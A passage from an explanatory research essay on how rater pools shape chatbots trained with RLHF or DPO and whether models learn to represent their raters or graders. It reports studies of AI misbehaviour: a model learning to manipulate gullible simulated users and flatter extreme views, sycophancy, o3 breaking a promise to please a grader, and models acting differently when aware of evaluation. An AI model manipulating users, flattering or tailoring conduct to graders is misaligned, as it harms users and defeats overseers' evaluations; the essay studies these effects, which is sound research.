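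Within each pair, the more lenient group produced the model that scored worse. Men rated answers as less toxic, and the models trained on their ratings were more toxic. Conservative and Black participants rated answers as more emotionally aware, and their models showed less emotional awareness. DPO learns only which of two answers is better, so uniform leniency should not affect it. On a five-point scale, however, a lenient rater may give both answers the same mark, which leaves DPO no preference to learn from. The gaps could therefore reflect how much the models learned from each group, as well as any difference in the groups' values. Researchers could separate the two by asking new raters from each group which model they prefer. If the groups have different values, each should prefer the model trained on its own group's ratings.

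### Effects on the scale nobody trained

Ali and colleagues also scored each model on the scale it had not been trained on. The women's and men's models did not differ significantly in emotional awareness (p = 0.86). The models that differed in emotional awareness by raters' politics or race did not differ significantly in toxicity (p = 0.50 and 0.88).

The two scales are not independent, though. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings also cut toxicity by about 0.146, 60% as much as training on toxicity ratings did. If the gap in emotional awareness between the liberal and conservative models had carried over at the same rate, they would have differed by about 0.09 in toxicity. The study detected a toxicity gap less than half that size between the women's and men's models, so it would probably have found this one. Evidently, what the raters had in common affected toxicity too,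 while the difference between liberals and conservatives carried over much less, if at all.

The result for women and men is less informative because, by the same reasoning, their toxicity gap would produce a gap of only 0.01 in emotional awareness, too small for the study to detect. Neither scale measures political opinions or vocabulary, so the experiment does not show whether a group's ratings can shift those.

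### Raters against rating methods

Agreement within the groups was low. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 for both women and men. Knowing that a rater is a woman therefore gives little help in predicting how she will rate a particular answer.

Some technical choices changed the models more than the raters' gender did.

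| Change | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Female instead of male raters | 0.035 |
| Five-point instead of two-point scale | 0.044 |
| Every rating kept, instead of a majority vote | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |
| Every rating kept, instead of only unanimous ones | 0.203 |

Some of these differences come from the amount of data. Raters agreed unanimously on only about 15% of the answers, so the version trained on unanimous ratings had roughly 260 answers to learn from, compared with 5,475 ratings when the researchers kept everything. The two-point scale also reduced the data by dropping neutral ratings. But the amount of data cannot explain everything. Averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote both leave one label per answer, yet averaging cut toxicity by 0.229 and the majority vote cut it by 0.158.

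If one company's raters use a five-point scale and another's choose between two options, the companies' models could differ more because of the rating format than because the raters are different people.

### Neutral conversations from four countries

A small Stanford project tested whether a model can pick up raters' opinions from their feedback on nonpolitical conversations. *Do LLMs learn hidden preferences from neutral feedback*, a forum post about the project, describes four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model. Each copy was trained with DPO on about 600 comparisons from PRISM's neutral conversations, rated by people in one of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico). The American copy used slightly more colons and the British copy more question marks, but only three of 22 style features differed reliably. On GlobalOpinionQA, no copy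 was reliably closer to its own country's opinions than the others were. A classifier trying to distinguish American from British output by style was right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This is weak evidence that opinions don't transfer. The model and datasets were tiny, PRISM's raters judged different conversations, and with only one training run per country, the raters' effect can't be distinguished from chance. The website LessWrong automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written with heavy help from language models. The rejection doesn't show that the experiment was flawed, but the result should be independently replicated before anyone relies on it.

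### Planting a bias on purpose

If a study finds no effect, the raters may not have differed, or the training may have been unable to pass on their differences. Researchers can tell these apart by planting a known bias in the ratings. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) did this with pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. They signed each answer with a first name that suggested the writer's gender and whether the writer was White or Black. Then they simulated 60 raters who judged the answers partly on quality and partly on the name.

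On average, the simulated raters favoured women's names and Black-coded names by about 1.0 in log-odds, so they chose the favoured name about 73% of the time when the answers were equally good. One third of the raters had the opposite racial preference. The starting models used each kind of name about half the time.

| Probability of the favoured name | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, Qwen 0.5B | 0.498 | 0.964 |
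| Woman's name, Llama 8B | 0.465 | 0.967 |
| Black-coded name, Qwen 0.5B | 0.517 | 0.991 |
| Black-coded name, Llama 8B | 0.521 | 0.986 |

The results barely varied over three random seeds. In the race result, the minority view almost disappeared from the models' output. A third of the raters disagreed with the preference for Black-coded names, so those names won about 67% of the pairs that differed only in the name. After training, the models used them about 99% of the time.

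Real raters' preferences had less predictable effects. Ferrara and colleagues also used MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people made 30,847 judgments. These raters favoured much longer answers about 73% of the time, and answers with Markdown formatting (such as headings and bullet points) about as often. DPO made the smaller model's answers 96 tokens longer, an increase of a third. But the share of answers with formatting rose by only 3.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. So even an accurate measurement of what raters like is not enough to predict how strongly a model will pick it up.

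The paper also gives a mathematical reason for comparing groups of raters. Suppose answer A contains a feature, such as the word "delve", and answer B does not. If rater k's personal leaning towards the feature is θₖ, then

log-odds that rater k prefers A = r(A) − r(B) + θₖ

Adding 0.5 to r(A) and subtracting 0.5 from every rater's θ leaves all the predictions unchanged. So no amount of data from a single pool can show whether answers with "delve" are better or everyone in the pool likes the word. The shift doesn't change the difference between two raters' leanings, so that difference can be estimated from the data if shared comparisons link the raters. This is another reason for both groups to judge the same answers.

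Ferrara and colleagues use the formula to correct for bias. Their version of DPO estimates each rater's leaning during training and keeps the model from learning the part common to all raters. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift towards the favoured names. The estimated leanings correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for gender and 0.98 for race. The same method could measure how much real raters lean towards a word or a dialect, but it requires a dataset that records who made each judgment. Ferrara and colleagues know of no such public dataset whose answers carry markers of gender or race, and they name language variety as a natural next test.

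### How much a rater's background predicts

The planted bias was strong, and most of the raters shared it. Researchers have found much weaker links between real raters' demographics and their judgments.

Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, analysed ten sets of ratings of qualities such as toxicity, politeness and irony. Raters' traits, which in some sets included attitudes as well as demographics, explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in ratings, with 2.9% for offensiveness and 1.4% for politeness. By contrast, traits including attitudes explained 72% of the variation in how Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election.

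Their regression allows a trait to raise or lower all of a person's ratings, but not to change which texts the person rates higher. Preference training depends on how people rank texts, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how much two pools would disagree about pairs of answers.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B, set up like a reward model, to predict the rating a particular person would give a particular text. Their data covered 2,614 American raters and five tasks. In one task, from the DICES dataset, people judge the safety of conversations with chatbots, which is close to what chatbot raters do. The researchers gave the model either the text alone or the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, and trained each version with 30 random seeds.

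Demographic information improved the model's predictions when the test included people whose other ratings were in the training data. When the test used new people, the improvement almost vanished. To find out why, Orlikowski and colleagues separated raters with a unique combination of traits from those who shared theirs with many others, and found that most of the improvement came from the unique raters. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her, and the model learns her individual habits rather than anything general about women like her. Giving the model an ID number for each rater worked much better than giving it demographic information.

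Sorensen and colleagues reached a similar result with other methods. They predicted new people's ratings from their demographics, from some of their earlier ratings, or from a short description of their values that a language model wrote from those ratings. Demographics added little on DICES and a hate speech dataset, but a lot on OpinionQA, where party affiliation is very informative. Demographics also added little on PRISM, but that dataset is small and the results were noisy.

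Raters do fall into types based on their values, though. Sorensen and colleagues sorted the DICES raters into only two types, and this kept 60% of the information that could be gained from knowing the individual rater. So two pools of raters with the same mix of ages, races and genders could still train a chatbot to different standards of safety if one included more people of one type.

At least one study found demographics more informative. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) introduces a model with components that can specialize in different demographic groups. It outperformed the other models tested for every group on a toxicity dataset with diverse raters and low agreement. Demographics may matter more for some tasks, or a model may need a suitable design to use them.

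The explanation for "delve" depends on people from different countries preferring different words, which none of this work measured. All of Orlikowski and colleagues' raters were American.

### How many raters a test needs

Even if raters' demographics only weakly predict their ratings, they could still affect a model, because tuning amplifies small differences. But the weak link makes it hard to tell whether an effect comes from demographics or from the particular individuals hired.

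Suppose that raters' leanings towards some wording vary with a standard deviation of 0.8 in log-odds within each group, the spread that Ferrara and colleagues gave their simulated raters. Suppose also that nationality explains 3% of the variation between people, about as much as traits explained in the offensiveness ratings. For two groups of equal size, the gap between their average leanings is then

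2 × 0.8 × √(0.03 / 0.97) ≈ 0.28

With ideal tuning at β = 0.1, this gap would make the odds of the wording 16 times as high in one group's model as in the other's. A weak link between raters' demographics and their preferences could therefore have a large effect on a model's wording.

But two pools of 40 people from the same country would also differ by chance, typically by

0.8 × √(2 / 40) ≈ 0.18

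which multiplies the odds by about 6. A company that replaced its 40 raters with their neighbours could see a wording become several times more or less common, with no change in demographics at all. If 20 people do most of the work, as at Anthropic, the typical chance gap is 0.25, almost as large as the national one.

A study would need about 130 raters per country to have an 80% chance of detecting the national gap at the usual 5% significance level. This is a minimum, because it ignores the error in measuring each person's leaning and the randomness of training. None of the experiments above recruited raters to test a difference in vocabulary. Far fewer raters would be enough to study opinions on questions where political party predicts people's answers well, but the comparisons would have to set one political position against another, which ordinary feedback data seldom does.

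Researchers could test the "delve" theory by recruiting 130 people each from Nigeria, India and the United States and showing them all the same pairs of answers, which would differ only in whether they use the word. They would train several copies of one model on each country's choices, and several more on the choices of randomly drawn mixed groups. They would then count "delve" in the models' output, along with words such as "tapestry" that the raters never judged. Cost should not be an obstacle, since Ali and colleagues paid their 1,095 participants about $6,000 in total.

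## Judging what a match with the raters shows about the model

If a careful study finds that a chatbot shares its raters' opinions or favourite words, and that only the raters' choices can explain the match, this would show that the raters changed the model, but not what the model learned. The model could have learned to produce those opinions or words directly (a direct imprint on the outputs), to please readers in general (generic approval seeking), or to represent these particular raters (a pool-specific rater model).

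### Where the explanations disagree

The three explanations can agree about the answers that the raters judged. They make different predictions in four other tests.

| Test | Direct imprint | Generic approval seeking | Pool-specific rater model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that no rater judged | Little change, except where answers resemble rewarded ones | A shift towards what most readers like | A shift towards these raters' own views |
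| Training on a different pool | A change wherever the two pools' choices differ | Little change | A change there, and also on topics that neither pool judged |
| Telling the model that someone else is judging | Little change | Little change if the new judge is another ordinary reader | The raters' particular tastes give way to the new judge's |
| Internal representations | Nothing that stands for a judge | A representation of what pleases readers in general | A representation of these raters, and altering it alters the answers |

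A change in a language model's opinions on topics that no rater judged is weak evidence that it has learned a model of the raters. People who support rent control tend to share other views, and a base model's training text reflects this, so training the model towards one view could also move it towards related views. A better test would use a combination of opinions that is common among the raters and rare elsewhere, such as support for rent control and strict views on divorce.

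A test that tells the model about a new judge also needs a careful comparison, because chatbots adapt to almost any audience. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that two open models, in some uses, gave different answers to Black and white users, or to women and men, on more than half of the questions. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) reports that AI agents used a more varied vocabulary when told that researchers were evaluating them than when told that researchers were only listening. A model could learn such adjustments from ordinary text, in which people write differently for different readers, so they do not show that the model uses a stored representation of its raters when nobody has mentioned a judge.

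### One pool, two policies

RLHF scores a policy (the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers) by its average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The reward depends only on the prompt and the answer, and the penalty only on the probabilities, so neither depends on how the network arrives at its answers.

Suppose everyone in a pool of raters prefers formal answers, so a formal answer earns a reward of 1 and a casual one earns 0. Model A writes formally out of habit. Model B represents its raters, computes from this representation that they like formality, and writes formally as a result. Both models earn 1 on every prompt and receive the same penalty, and a million more comparisons from the same pool would not change this. The score therefore does not favor either model, and a researcher who reads only their answers to these prompts cannot tell them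 apart.

Because training changes a network in small steps, it probably reaches the reward sooner by making formal wording slightly more likely than by building a representation of the judges. This is a reason to expect Model A, but a weaker one if the network already represents judges for some other purpose.

Hiring more varied raters doesn't help if the model has no information about which rater will judge each answer. The reward model averages over its raters, so it applies a single standard even when their tastes differ.

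Now suppose that 70% of prompts go to raters who prefer formal answers and 30% to raters who prefer casual ones, and that each reward reflects the taste of the rater who gave it. A cue in the prompt, such as British spelling, may indicate which group will judge the answer. The table shows the average reward, ignoring the penalty.

| How often the cue points to the right group | Always writing formally | Best use of the cue |
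|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 65% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 1.00 |

A cue that is right 70% of the time or less doesn't help the model, because always guessing the larger group is right at least as often. With a better cue, a model that tells the groups apart gets more reward, so training can favour it. The reward can therefore separate the two kinds of policy only if raters vary in ways the model can detect.

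A match with the raters is not enough to show that a model represents them. A model could earn the full reward through two habits, writing formally after "colour" and casually after "color", without representing either group of raters. To rule this out, a researcher would have to test whether the model also matches each group's preferences on matters that neither group judged.

### Raters the model can tell apart

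Users who rate a chatbot's answers are easier to tell apart than hired raters, because they write the prompts themselves. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users described a personal problem to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Users whose background information implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, while users who seemed independent did not.

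As the argument about cues predicts, the model learned to encourage harm mainly with the gullible users, even when they were only 2% of the total, and to behave properly with everyone else. In another setting, the model inferred users' politics from their questions and learned to agree with even the most extreme views. A chatbot trained this way would match the views of whoever is asking, so a survey might find that its opinions don't resemble the average opinion of its raters.

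The experiment doesn't show that the model had a picture of its raters in the stronger sense. Habits triggered by signs of gullibility would produce the same results, and the experiment did not test whether the model could predict these users' tastes in other matters.

### Tastes that many raters share

Generic approval seeking would explain why companies with different raters end up with similar chatbots, but only if different groups of raters reward the same things. The evidence for that is mixed.

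The best-known candidate is flattery. Williams, Carroll and colleagues credit Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2023) with showing that language models tend to confirm users' beliefs and providing some evidence that RLHF contributes to this. More recently, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared models' independent judgments of users' behaviour with their replies to those users. Many of the accounts of that behaviour came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The replies omitted or softened criticism that the same models had made in their judgments.

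Models can become more agreeable in some ways but not others. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that seven of nine models used more validating language in personalized replies, but on some questions, eight of the nine were less likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested whether people and reward models share such tastes. They rewrote answers to increase length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one at a time. Four reward models and three commercial chatbots then chose between the versions, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature.

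The reward models and chatbots often favoured the exaggerated version, and they disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of the feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. Formatting was the exception, because people liked lists too. Chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

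So the study does not show that people in general reward length, jargon and flattery. It also can't show that reward models favor them regardless of who the raters are, because all four learned from the same collection of comparisons. The preference for structure has better support because it appears in two separate groups. Structured answers beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time in a sample of the reward models' training data, and the study's own participants, recruited in the United States and Britain, also preferred them.

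The result for jargon is relevant to words like "delve". In the training sample, answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the jargon, people liked it less than this figure suggests, probably because jargon had appeared alongside other things that raters valued. The reward models still learned to favor it. A chatbot tuned on these rewards could therefore come to use more technical words even if nobody had liked them, and learning to predict the reward model perfectly would then lead it away from what the raters wanted.

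Raters also have similar reasons for their choices, according to Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, 2025). They had GPT-4o suggest reasons for 18,319 choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They then grouped 4,469 distinct reasons into 21 categories that covered more than 89% of them. Clarity applied to 48% of the choices, thoroughness to 39% and accuracy to 29%.

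These categories are so broad that almost any pool of raters would fit them. The list includes both conciseness and thoroughness, so two raters could disagree about every answer and still choose their reasons from it. Vodrahalli and colleagues asked 50 people to explain other people's choices, and the participants picked "other reasons" about 8% of the time. This suggests the list is fairly complete, but the study did not compare groups of raters.

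Generic approval seeking cannot explain every effect of feedback, since Ali and colleagues got different models when they trained on different groups' ratings. It remains a good explanation for habits that appear whoever does the rating, such as frequent use of bullet points.

### Patchwork opinions and narrow effects

In OpinionQA, OpenAI's tuned models were liberal on many subjects but conservative on religion. This seems to count against the idea that they represent their particular pool of raters, because a model that represented a typical liberal graduate would be more consistent.

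The raters' own views may have been inconsistent across topics, so the model's inconsistency would count against a rater model only if its mix of views differed from the raters' mix, which nobody recorded. The base model davinci was almost as inconsistent across topics as text-davinci-003, so the inconsistency may have nothing to do with the raters.

The other finding is that, in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, networks trained on liberals' ratings and networks trained on conservatives' ratings hardly differed beyond the scale used in training. If the networks had learned a model of their raters broad enough to guess a conservative's other views, the difference should have been wider. This is some evidence that they did not learn such a model, though only for fairly small networks trained on a modest number of ratings. Each network also learned from just one group, so by the argument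 about a fixed pool it had nothing to gain from representing that group.

### Changing what a model has read about its judge

A researcher can look for a rater model more directly by changing the information a language model has about its judge without changing its rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for graders, the automated processes that score a model's outputs, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The paper comes from the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI.

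Researchers trained two copies of a model to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other, the preferences were swapped. The documents described only what each side preferred and never how an AI model behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

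The researchers tested saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to finish the work. They compared the two conditions by the difference in log-odds:

gap = logit(rate if the grader favours the act) − logit(rate if the grader opposes it)

Here logit means the log-odds of a rate, and the other authority always takes the opposite side from the grader.

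| Saved copy of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A gap of 4.2 means the odds of breaking the promise were about 68 times as high in one condition as in the other, compared with about twice as high for the early copy. The 87% was close to the late copy's rate before it read any documents, so most of the difference comes from the documents describing an honest grader.

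The opposing preference matters because models can infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials with only one authority per set of documents, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of an invented European law on coding style. It adopted the style after reasoning that the leadership would endorse the law. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt has a different problem, since capable models may treat the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5 did so when the researchers tried this, and it sided with the user.

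Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier study by Marks and colleagues (2025) that used similar documents to give language models beliefs about what reward models prefer. The language models then generalized to act on those beliefs.

These results are evidence of explicit knowledge about a judge. The two copies differed only in what they had read about the judge, not in how they were rewarded, so a difference in their behaviour means that the model represents the judge and uses the information. Drift in vocabulary or opinion does not imply this, because rewarding a word or view makes it more common whether or not the model represents anyone.

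However, the knowledge came from documents, not from raters' choices. The experiments show that a model can use a description of its judge, but they don't show that it would learn one from thousands of comparisons. A chatbot could also have read real descriptions of its raters, since InstructGPT's survey and the theory that Nigerian raters like "delve" are both public. A model that tries to please its judges might act on such a description even if it is false, but nobody has tested this.

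### Models that represent a grader

Recent models do sometimes represent whoever scores them, even without planted documents. OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied o3's written reasoning during the same stage of training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no such tests. Reasoning about rewards and oversight also became more common on ordinary engineering tasks, but it appeared in only about 0.03% of replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

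A model can have specific but wrong ideas about who is judging it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes attributed its tests to Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that had not written them. On five of the tests, GPT-5's reasoning mentioned "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". A chatbot's internal model of its raters could likewise describe people who never rated anything, and its answers would then not match its real raters.

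Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 has the best evidence that awareness of a grader affects style. The researchers used a tool that translates a network's internal activity into sentences. These sentences often described the model as aware of being graded when its own text did not mention it. Usually the model only registered that a grader existed, but sometimes it seemed to be choosing actions to satisfy the grader.

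Researchers suppressed a model's internal representation of being graded while it did coding tasks. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions. Its reward for behaviour also fell. So these habits depended at least partly on a representation of a judge, although from the outside they look like ordinary turns of phrase.

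Rewriting the training prompts to look more like real use also reduced the habits, but it only modestly reduced the model's awareness of the grader. The researchers studied a version of Mythos 5 that differs from the released one, and the graders were AI models.

The forum post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B when it was told that a human would evaluate its answer and when it was told that a script would check it. The difference is a direction in the network's activity, and researchers can push the model either way along it. The human side promoted words such as "thoughtful", "insightful" and "warmly", as well as em dashes. In preliminary tests, pushing the model toward that side also made it more sycophantic.

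Qwen therefore seems to associate a human judge with a style that people now recognize as typical of chatbots. That fits generic approval seeking better than a model of a specific pool of raters, because the direction distinguishes people from machines, not one group of people from another. The direction may not be mainly about judges, since a commenter who recreated it found it slightly closer to the difference between grading for correctness and grading for quality (cosine similarity 0.76, where 1 means the same direction) than to the difference between a machine and a human grader (0.66). Results from this method are also noisy, because pushing the model along a random direction of the same size changed how often it leaked information in a safety test, from 94% at one extreme to 48% at the other.

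Smaller open models seldom mention being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) scored 3,000 outputs from each of several models on prompts that test honesty, and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no sign of awareness. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 showed signs of awareness in 0.5% of outputs as a base model, 3.7% after training on demonstrations and 2.5% after DPO. It picked up verbal habits such as "pesto" during the same stages, so the habits could have formed without awareness of a judge. But a model may also represent a judge without mentioning it, as Mythos 5 did.

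### How much a match should count

The argument about a fixed pool also works in favour of the rater model. If training cannot distinguish the two policies, a match is evidence neither for nor against a rater model. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher starts out thinking that a direct imprint is 80% likely, generic approval seeking 15% and a pool-specific rater model 5%.

| Explanation | Before seeing a match | Chance of a match if true | After seeing a match |
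|---|---|---|---|
| Direct imprint | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| Generic approval seeking | 15% | 30% | 5.6% |
| Pool-specific rater model | 5% | 90% | 5.6% |

The match slightly raises the probability of a rater model, but only by making generic approval seeking less likely. A direct imprint remains 16 times as likely as a rater model. Which of the two is more likely therefore depends on the starting probabilities, and someone could reasonably argue that 5% is too low for a rater model.

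The best argument for a higher figure is that language models already have many of the abilities needed. Predicting text well means working out who is writing and for whom, and a chatbot can crudely imitate a Russian's or a Republican's opinions on request. Using one representation of the judge might be simpler for a network than storing thousands of separate habits. The research on o3 and Mythos 5 shows that at least some models represent their judges, often without mentioning them, and that this can affect style.

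This argument is stronger for the models of 2026 than for the chatbots that started the debate. Sensitivity to the grader grew over o3's reinforcement learning, and InstructGPT had far less reinforcement learning. The graders in these studies were also automated, and coding tasks often contain clues to what the tests will check. Hired raters in 2022 left no such clues, and a reward model trained on their judgments scored the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. If InstructGPT had represented any judge, it would have been more useful to represent the reward model than the raters.

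Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to test whether a chatbot has a model of its human raters. They would give one copy documents in which its raters like "delve" and its users dislike it, and give another copy documents in which these preferences are reversed. If the first copy used "delve" more, the chatbot must be using information about its raters to choose words. To find out whether a chatbot can learn its raters' preferences from their choices alone, they would need to tune a model on the choices of a group of raters that no document describes, then test whether it can predict those raters' preferences on matters they never judged.
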